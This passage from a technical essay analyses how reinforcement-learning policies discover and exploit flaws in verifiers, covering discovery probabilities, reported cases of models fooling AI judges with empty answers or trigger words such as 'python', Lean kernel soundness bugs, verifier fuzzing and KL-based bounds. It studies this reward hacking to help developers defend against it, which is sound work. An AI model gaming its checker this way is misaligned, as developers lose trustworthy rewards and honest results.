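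The other requirements are also hard to meet with language. Adding "not" can make a true claim false, so similar texts need not have similar losses. The sample must also include an example near every possible input. If the inputs have 20 dimensions and each dimension is split into ten intervals, there are $10^{20}$ cells. Even if all the cells are equally likely, it would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ examples to be 99% sure of covering them. Hammond and Adam-Day themselves describe worst-case optimisation as inherently intractable for very complex real-world problems, and they offer the proposition as a sketch of the conditions that would help.

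Proposition 9 concerns the worst *input* for a given prover and verifier, so covering other provers also requires the equilibrium in Theorem 8.

Proposition 10 replaces the large sample with an adversary, a third player that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the prover and verifier do worst. A prover and verifier form an approximate equilibrium of the original game exactly when some adversary forms an approximate equilibrium of the three-player game with them. The prover and verifier can fall short of their optimal strategies by the same tolerances as before, but the adversary must find the worst claims exactly. If the adversary is a trained model, its training may also fail to find them.

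The available results on gradient descent are weaker than these theorems require. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a method in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier, and the verifier's updates account for how the prover will respond. This method converges locally with high probability to the neighbourhood of a *local* Stackelberg equilibrium. The exact updates are intractable when the prover has many parameters, and their experiments use simpler methods. Even an exact local equilibrium compares the prover only with others in a limited region of parameter space. A prover outside that region might still fool the verifier, and a longer training run or a different starting model could produce such a prover.

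## When does training find a rare flaw in the verifier?

A training run may never find a prover that fools the verifier, even if one exists. Whether it does depends on how often the policy writes a false proof that the verifier accepts, how strongly training reinforces that proof, and what kind of error the verifier makes.

### Flaws and unlucky coins

Let $a(y)$ be the probability, over the verifier's coins, that it accepts a false proof $y$. A policy $\pi$ defending a false claim then succeeds with probability

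$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y).$$

Suppose two verifiers each accept one in a million of the false proofs that the starting model writes. The first makes only coin errors. Like the twenty-round graph protocol, it accepts any given false proof with probability about one in a million. The second has a flaw that makes it always accept a particular one-millionth of these proofs and always reject the rest.

Both verifiers have the same error rate before training. Training can't raise the first verifier's error, because the sum is $10^{-6}$ for every policy. A policy that writes only proofs from the flaw succeeds against the second verifier every time. Running the check twice lowers the first verifier's error to $10^{-12}$ but leaves the second's unchanged.

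Adding more judges helps only if they have different flaws. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Random grading errors behave much like coin errors. Suppose a grader accepts each wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects each correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever else the answers contain. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$, a difference of

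$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the learning signal has the same direction as with a perfect grader but is $J$ times as strong. A grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers at random has $J = 0.8$. The policy learns more slowly, but every wrong answer has the same expected reward.

### The chance of finding a flaw

If the policy writes a proof from the flaw with probability $p$, the chance that at least one appears in $N$ training samples is

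$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

In a run with $10^7$ samples, a flaw that the starting model hits once in $10^6$ outputs should come up 10 times, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 22,000. A flaw that the model hits once in $10^9$ outputs has about a 1% chance of coming up. A flaw has an even chance of coming up if the model hits it about once in 14 million outputs.

These figures assume that $p$ stays constant, but training changes it even before the first hit. For example, a policy that learns to write longer proofs may become more likely to trigger a flaw in how the verifier processes long proofs, or less likely to trigger one in how it processes short proofs.

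The calculation also covers only one flaw and one training run. Training is as likely to find a flaw in a verifier with a thousand separate flaws, each with a probability of $10^{-9}$, as in one with a single flaw at $10^{-6}$. If a developer trains a hundred models against a verifier with a single flaw at $10^{-9}$, the chance that at least one model finds it is about 63%.

### What happens after the first hit

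If the verifier accepts exactly one of the $G$ responses in a GRPO group, that response has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of 16, this is about 3.9, and each of the other responses has an advantage of about $-0.26$.

The false response's advantage is smaller if the verifier also accepts correct responses in the group. If it accepts eight correct responses along with the false one, the false one's advantage is only 0.88. If the other fifteen are all correct and accepted, the advantage is zero. Training therefore reinforces an accepted false proof most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

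One hit may still change the policy very little. A policy with only two possible responses shows how long reinforcement can take. Let the verifier accept the first response, which exploits the flaw, and reject the second. Write the probability of the first as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The average reward is $p$, and its gradient is $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. If training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, then

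$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

For small $p$, the growth rate contains $p$ twice. The policy rarely produces the response, so the gradient is small, and a given change in $z$ also moves a small probability only slightly. Integrating from an initial probability $p_0$ to $1/2$ gives the escape time:

$$T = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{p_0}.$$

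A flaw that the prover initially exploits with a probability of one in a million takes about a million units of time to reach 50%. Half of that time passes before the probability doubles. The climb from 1% to 50% takes only about 108 units, so a graph of the prover's success rate would look flat for almost the whole run and then jump.

GRPO speeds up the escape, but the time it takes is still proportional to $1/p_0$. While $p$ is much smaller than $1/G$, nearly every group that contains a hit contains only one, so the average update to $z$ is $p\sqrt{G-1}$ instead of about $p$. With groups of 16, this makes the escape about four times as fast. By contrast, an idealised update that doubled the odds of the accepted response at every step would raise its probability from one in a million to one half in 20 steps.

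Real policies have more than two responses, and an honest solution competes with the flaw. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the equation for two accepted responses to the same problem, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, when the policy has separate parameters for every response. If $V$ is the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's output, then up to a constant factor

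$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V).$$

Training favors the more common response. If the policy writes a correct proof 20% of the time and a false one that the verifier accepts once in a million, the false proof becomes even rarer relative to the correct one, and this change stops as $V$ approaches 1. Under these assumptions, a rare flaw is a danger mainly on problems where correct proofs are at least as rare as the false proofs that exploit the flaw.

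Parameter sharing complicates this, because an update that favours one response also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for the general case. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Let $\mathbf{e}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of producing an accepted error, a correct response and a rejected response. Under the exact gradient, $q$ rises exactly when

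$$(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c})\cdot(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{r}) + q\,|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{c}|^2 > 0.$$

The second term is a feedback loop: the more accepted errors there are, the more they contribute to the gradient. For a rare flaw $q$ is tiny, and the first term usually decides. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. A flaw can therefore spread before it has earned much reward of its own, if the habit that triggers it tends to come with good answers. (Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal that this is happening.)

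### Flaws that many problems share

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a false proof that works on one problem becomes more likely on others too. Whether this helps or harms the flaw depends on how many problems it works on. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a fraction $u$ of problems, and the model gives that answer equally often on all of them. The answer's reward, less the average, is $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where the verifier rejects it. The average push is

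$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

Training makes an answer that works on 30% of problems more likely while the policy's pass rate is 20%, and less likely once the pass rate is 80%. This simplifies a result by Li, Pandey and Chen, who weight each problem by how often the model gives that answer to it and by how strongly the problems' gradients overlap.

*Soundness Against Every Prover and the Provers That Training Finds* tests how sharing a flaw across problems affects training. It uses 64 multiplication problems and a model small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer on each problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the share of false answers among accepted ones fell by 10 percentage points when every problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points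 when all the problems shared one, although the verifier's error rate was the same in both cases. In a separate comparison under exact gradients, sharing no longer made a difference when each problem had its own copy of the model.

The planted wrong answers already made up about 13% of the starting model's accepted answers, so the experiment measures reinforcement rather than discovery. A model with about 100,000 parameters may also be a poor guide to larger ones. Still, the experiment suggests an explanation for a reassuring result that Gupta and Joshi report, in which leaky test suites for programming tasks accepted some wrong programs, but the share of rewarded wrong programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. The leaks in those suites differ from task to task, so learning to exploit one may not help the model much with the next. Li, Pandey and Chen offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

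### Random errors against errors with a trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer, and introduced controlled errors into the checker. Some versions accepted wrong answers at random. Others accepted every answer close to the correct one, or every output containing a certain word. They trained with a variant of GRPO, using four responses per problem, and each run produced 128,000 outputs over 500 steps.

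The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training.

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20%, at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 50%, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| All within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
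| All in outputs with the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| All in outputs with the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The Qwen model scored about three points lower when trained with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. With a checker that a single word could trigger, the model either ended up far worse than before training or stopped improving early.

The two words had such different effects because the models used them in different kinds of answers. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Soon the checker accepted almost everything, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote a program, made up the program's output and gave that as its answer. Training reinforced this habit in place of real arithmetic.

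Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity that they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the outputs that contain it and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect checker. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Suppose 20% of all outputs are correct. Then $C(t)$ is about $+0.5$ if 40% of the outputs with the trigger are correct, and about $-0.25$ if only 10% are.

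To separate conditional advantage from initial frequency, they repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run per phrase. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse if they were frequent, but mostly died out and did no harm if they were rarer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they were rarer at first, because the model picked them up along with correct reasoning. This fits the first term in Moya and colleagues' condition.

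Small differences between phrases separated the last group from the collapses. One phrase appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs and had a conditional advantage of $-0.13$. The run that rewarded it ended with 2% of answers correct. Another phrase appeared in 5.9% of outputs and had a conditional advantage of $-0.14$, but the run that rewarded it ended with 89% correct, close to the result with a perfect checker.

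"Rare" in this experiment means about one output in twenty, because the phrases all had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%. The results are therefore little evidence about flaws that appear in one output in a million. A run of 128,000 outputs would have about a 12% chance of containing such a flaw even once.

Egashira and colleagues used a checker that would pass any wrong answer containing the word "python", so its worst-case error was 1. But when they started from a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training. The flaw had no effect on that model, and its learning curve looked like the one with a perfect checker.

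Gupta and Joshi also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted with probability 80%, training slowed down but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all. They attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses a perfect checker's verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A likelier reason is that a correct answer earns the full reward every time, while a wrong answer with the trigger earns only half of it on average, so training favors correct answers once the model is good enough at arithmetic. On problems that the model can't learn to solve, a wrong answer with an unreliable trigger would still earn more reward on average than a wrong answer without it.

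The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the experimenters chose the flaws, and most were easy to trigger.

### Judges that collapsed in training

Policies have also found flaws that nobody planted. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge saw the reference answer and replied "yes" or "no". They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of the 8,000 the run produced.

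Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 3 of 10 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Within each set, the runs differed only in their random seed. The ten GSM8K runs had 25, 36, 67, 70, 77, 95, 144, 236, 275 and 5,629 accepted wrong outputs. In the worst run, 70% of all outputs were wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The average is 665 and the median 86, so neither alone describes the risk well. A developer who trained a single model on MATH would have had about an even chance of seeing no collapse.

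The most common exploit the policy learned was to write nothing. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted were empty.

The discovery calculation helps explain why some seeds didn't collapse. In a run of 8,000 outputs, a flaw has an even chance of appearing if the policy hits it about once in 11,500 outputs. A run can also hit a flaw a few times without reinforcing it enough for it to take over. The results don't show which of these happened in those runs.

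Li, Wu and Liu's other experiments show how much depends on the match between policy and judge:

- A policy with 7 billion parameters, trained against the same judge on MATH, got 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs accepted in three runs. None reached the threshold. The larger model solved more problems honestly, so it had less to gain from the flaw.
- With a judge that writes out its reasoning before deciding, all five runs collapsed, and the judge accepted wrong answers in about half of all outputs. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, the judge supplied one itself and then approved it.
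- With a third judge, Omni-Judge, the small policy did not collapse. A separate search had found strings that fooled this judge on more than 96% of problems in three of four datasets, but the policy never wrote them.

The Omni-Judge figure comes from a test that favors the attacker. A string replaces the whole solution, and the judge counts as fooled on a problem if any one string from a large pool works. On the same test, the judge that collapsed was fooled on every problem. Training therefore exploited only one of two judges with nearly the same measured weakness.

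In other cases the decline was gradual. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions, using a judge to mark which criteria each answer met. With a weak judge, about 39% of the newly credited criteria did not deserve credit at the start, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Scores on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger judge, the scores kept rising. Training doesn't have to find a flaw this common by chance, because the policy encounters it from the first step.

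Gupta and Joshi collect further cases. In one, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted as a solution. In another, experimenters planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2* that an AI agent in training found a weakness in the language-model judge inside their first verifier, and that an extra check stopped the agent from exploiting it.

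Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few used one with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Bugs in proof checkers

A bug in a formal proof checker is the extreme case of a rare flaw. If the checker accepts a proof of "False", every other statement follows from it, so the worst-case error is 1. Yet an ordinary attempt at a theorem is very unlikely to trigger such a bug.

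Lean's kernel had two bugs of this kind in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's maintainers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

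The second bug was worse, because it worked even against Comparator. skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the developers released a fix within an hour. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists every release of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as vulnerable, so the flaw had remained through years of use by mathematicians.

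A checker can also fail outside its kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The proof exploited an error in a low-level function for cutting up text. The error affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the company had found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

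The usual defence is to run a second, independently written checker. This is very effective against a prover that finds bugs only by chance. If a policy triggers a bug in each checker once in a million outputs, and the two events are independent, it fools both once in $10^{12}$ outputs. A run of $10^7$ samples then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of even one success. Fooling just one checker earns no reward, so training can't teach the policy to fool one first and then the other.

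A deliberate attacker can combine two bugs on purpose. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an external checker called nanoda didn't have the July bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. (The Riemann hypothesis proof went through its checks in November, after these fixes.)

People found the bugs described in these reports, with AI models helping them search code or write proofs. None of the reports describes a policy that found a bug through reward. This limits how much the discovery calculation can reassure us, because it treats $p$ as the chance of an accident. For a model that can't reason about its verifier, $p$ may well be one in a billion or less. A model that can read the verifier's code and look for mistakes might try an exploit far more often, especially on a theorem it can't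 prove honestly.

### Searching the verifier first

A developer can look for flaws in the verifier before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, June 2026) proposes testing verifiers by fuzzing, a method from software security in which a program generates many awkward inputs to see which ones cause errors. Ray's system runs each input through both the verifier and a stricter reference version. Any input that the verifier accepts and the reference version rejects points to a possible flaw.

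Ray planted typical programming mistakes in three small verifiers. One checked arithmetic answers, one checked commands to software tools and one tested short programs. The flawed verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs that the fuzzer generated, respectively, while the strict versions accepted none. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the arithmetic verifier's false positives from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching removed the rest.

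A search given only the verifier's verdicts found the flaws easily. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, it took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and it never took more than four. When Ray used a simple search to optimise the flawed arithmetic verifier's reward, the reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct.

Ray also tested three existing open-source validators:

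- Math-verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number in passing without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as errors depends on the rules of the task.
- A checker based on the algebra program SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could also read fewer of the answers, 76% compared with 90%.
- A validator for tool commands accepted none of 80 bad commands, but only because it could not read any of them. Its score of zero says nothing about its judgement.

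The study shows that fuzzing finds common mistakes with little effort, but it does not show that fuzzing finds rare ones. Ray planted the main flaws, used a fixed pool of answer templates and did not train a language model. The strict verifiers' false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

The discovery formula also applies to the fuzzer. A test of 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of hitting a flaw that comes up once in a million outputs, while a training run with $10^7$ samples should hit it ten times. If the fuzzer draws from the same distribution as the policy, it will usually miss what training finds. To find these flaws with fewer samples, it has to concentrate on outputs that are likely to fool the verifier.

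Li, Wu and Liu did this for language-model judges. They used several models' own predictions to generate short, natural-looking strings and kept those that changed a verdict from "no" to "yes". They then trained the 30-billion-parameter judge to reject such strings and repeated the reinforcement learning. None of the 20 new runs collapsed, compared with 8 of 20 before. The judge accepted 74 empty outputs, down from 11,594, so the repair also closed the exploit that the policies had found on their own. But a new search on two other models still produced strings that fooled the repaired judge on about 10% of problems.

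When a search finds more flaws than a developer can repair, the number of accepted wrong answers each repair would remove is a poor guide to which should come first. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number. One removed a single answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed scattered answers that were each accepted on only one. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the model was on average 38 percentage points more accurate with the first repair than with the second. At the lower rate, the difference was 8 points.

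A test before training can also predict what kind of failure to expect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that explain why a security policy allows or blocks an action, using policies for which a program can compute exactly which reasons are relevant. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough reasons but did not penalise irrelevant ones. A test before training found that it gave the worse of two explanations the higher score 21% of the time, and that it tended to score explanations too high. During training, the model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight reasons when only three decided the matter. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The damage recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied, and the test did not predict how large it would be.

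A developer with an expensive but reliable verifier can also use it for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly overcame the plateaus, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse that "python" caused. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

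## Does keeping the prover close to its starting model protect the verifier?

A developer who can't find a rare flaw in the verifier can still try to stop the prover from exploiting it. If the starting model almost never writes a false proof that exploits the flaw, and training changes the model only slightly, the trained prover should rarely write one either. How much protection this gives depends on how one measures the change.

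### A cap on every output

Let $F$ be the set of false proofs in the flaw, and let $e = \pi_0(F)$ be the probability that the starting model $\pi_0$ writes one of them for a given prompt. Suppose training multiplies no output's probability by more than $C$, so that $\pi(y) \leq C\,\pi_0(y)$ for every $y$. Adding up over $F$ gives

$$\pi(F) \leq C e.$$

With $e = 10^{-6}$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the trained prover exploits the flaw at most 0.1% of the time. This bound is the strongest formal version of the claim that a trained prover is safer than the worst one. It requires neither a soundness theorem nor knowledge of which outputs are in $F$. Weighting the same sum by the verifier's acceptance probabilities shows that the trained prover's total error is at most $C$ times the starting model's. The class of policies that obey the cap also has an exact description, unlike "every policy that gradient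 descent could reach".

The cap also limits how often the prover can write honest proofs. If the starting model writes a correct proof 1% of the time, then with $C = 100$ the trained prover could succeed every time, while its use of the flaw stays at or below 0.01%. If the starting model writes a correct proof only once in 100,000 attempts, the same cap limits the trained prover's success rate to 0.1%.

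### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Jessica Taylor proposed a decision rule, the *quantilizer*, that obeys such a cap by construction. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. This makes those actions $1/q$ times as likely and rules out the rest, so $C = 1/q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

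*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, restates Taylor's proof that this is the best possible trade-off. Among strategies that make no action more than $t$ times as likely, the quantilizer with $q = 1/t$ earns the most reward. A strategy that exceeds the limit on even one action has a worse guarantee, because that action might carry all the hidden cost.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a practical relative. The developer draws $n$ outputs from the starting model and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. The result can come from the flaw only if at least one of the $n$ outputs did, so its probability is at most $ne$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. If no two outputs have the same score, then

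$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = G(y)^n - G^-(y)^n,$$

where $G(y)$ is the probability that a random output scores no higher than $y$, and $G^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The two differ by $\pi_0(y)$, and $a^n - b^n \leq n(a-b)$ for numbers between 0 and 1, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely.

The bound is nearly exact for a rare flaw. If the claim is false and the verifier accepts only proofs in $F$, best-of-1,000 sampling finds a one-in-a-million flaw almost 0.1% of the time. The guarantee applies only to the sampling procedure, so a model that learns to imitate the selected outputs could still raise some probabilities by more than a factor of $n$.

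### The weaker bound from KL divergence

Developers seldom control the largest ratio. They usually measure or penalise the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the trained policy's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Let $p = \pi(F)$. Sorting the outputs into just two groups, inside the flaw and outside it, cannot increase the divergence, so

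$$p \ln\frac{p}{e} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-e} \leq \mathrm{KL}.$$

Since $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is never below $-\ln 2$, this gives

$$p \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/e)}.$$

For $e = 10^{-6}$, the denominator is about 13.8. A policy 1 nat from its starting model may exploit the flaw up to 12% of the time, and a policy 10 nats away up to 77%. These limits are only slightly loose. Solving the two-group inequality exactly gives 9.5% and 76%, and some policies reach those figures.

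The policy that exploits the flaw in 9.5% of its outputs does so about 95,000 times as often as the starting model. The logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and weighting it by 9.5% adds 1.1 nats to the KL divergence. A policy that exploited the flaw every time would have a divergence of only 13.8 nats from exploiting it.

Making the flaw rarer does little to lower the cap. If repairs to the verifier cut $e$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$, the cap at 1 nat falls from 12% to 8%, whereas $Ce$ would fall a thousandfold. Averaging the divergence over prompts can also hide exploitation that is concentrated on a few of them. With $e = 10^{-6}$, a policy that always exploits the flaw on 1% of prompts and is unchanged on the rest has an average divergence of only 0.14 nats.

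### KL penalties and the size of the reward

A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ changes the training objective to $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Beirami and colleagues note that the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. If the reward is always 0 or 1, that policy makes no output more than $\exp(1/\beta)$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. This cap is 28 with $\beta = 0.3$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, so a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance under $\pi_0$ can rise to at most a 2.2% chance. With $\beta = 0.04$ the cap is 70 billion, which gives no protection.

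Coefficients large enough to help can also reduce the model's ability to solve problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In one domain, the model trained with $\beta = 0.3$ solved only 21% of problems within eight tries, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses verified solutions instead. In another domain, the same penalty did slightly better than rehearsal. The cap of $\exp(1/\beta)$ also depends on training reaching the exact optimum without rescaling rewards. GRPO does rescale them, by dividing by their standard deviation.

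With unbounded rewards, there is no such cap, even at the optimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models that give numerical scores. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a divergence from the starting model below $\epsilon$. The construction raises the probability of scores above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ to the average score however large $t$ is, while the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy may be no better than the starting model in true quality.

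An accept-or-reject verifier avoids this failure because exploiting a flaw with probability $p$ can add at most $p$ to the average reward. It is still vulnerable to the jump on a rare event.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and they searched for strings of tokens that one of the models overrated. The best string was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise reward by only about 0.02. By the same formula, $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$ for raising an output's probability from $q$ to $\alpha$, bringing a one-in-a-million flaw up to 1% adds about 0.09 nats. A KL penalty therefore defends well against long strings of gibberish but poorly against short, natural triggers such as the word "python" or an empty answer.

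A lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also supports this conclusion. When the penalty is summed over tokens and the reward depends only on the final answer, changing the few answer tokens incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole chain of reasoning.

### Penalising the ratio itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm:

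$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right].$$

Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy that the trainer uses, and $r$ their correlation on the starting model's behaviour. Write $\Delta$ for the change in average reward from the starting model to the trained policy, in units of the standard deviation under the starting model. For a prover that writes a single response, Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues becomes

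$$\Delta_R \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\tilde R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has also improved. For a rare flaw, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar bound, $\pi(F) \leq \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,e}$.

The three measures can be compared using best-of-1,000 sampling. Its KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is at most about 500, by a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). The table gives the cap on the flaw that follows from each fact alone.

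| Known about the policy | Cap if $e = 10^{-6}$ | Cap if $e = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio is 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Chi-squared divergence is 500 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| KL divergence is 5.9 nats | 48% | 32% |

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where the proxy reward was known to be misleading. In the language-model environment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median score was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared, a difference smaller than the spread among the KL runs. Chi-squared gave the best result in four of the five environments. But a developer who can't observe the true reward couldn't pick the best coefficient this way.

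They also distinguish a policy's choices at each step from the situations those choices lead to. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the possible penalties on step-by-step choices can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Penalizing changes in choices is equivalent to penalizing changes in situations for a single response, but the two can differ for a prover that goes through many rounds with a verifier.

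### How far training moves current models

Many training runs have no penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then does not involve the starting model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs with the penalty coefficient set to zero and cites findings that a penalty can hurt when the reward is exact. The method in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If each phase between replacements can make an output ten times as likely, six phases can make it a million times as likely.

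Small updates accumulate in the same way. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that a single update on the policy's own outputs can move the policy only a limited KL divergence. But an output that becomes 1% more likely with each update is a million times as likely after about 1,390 updates.

The changes look modest at the level of individual tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning in *Sparse but Critical*. Next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with a method that has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% with a more conservative method. At the positions where the first method changed them substantially, only about 5% of the trained model's top choices had a probability below 1% before training.

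However, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so doubling the probability of each of 20 tokens makes the response about a million times as likely. Meng and colleagues found that, under the conservative method, inserting about 38 of the trained model's tokens per response raised the starting model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 8% to over 25%. Training can therefore change few tokens and still produce a very large $C$.

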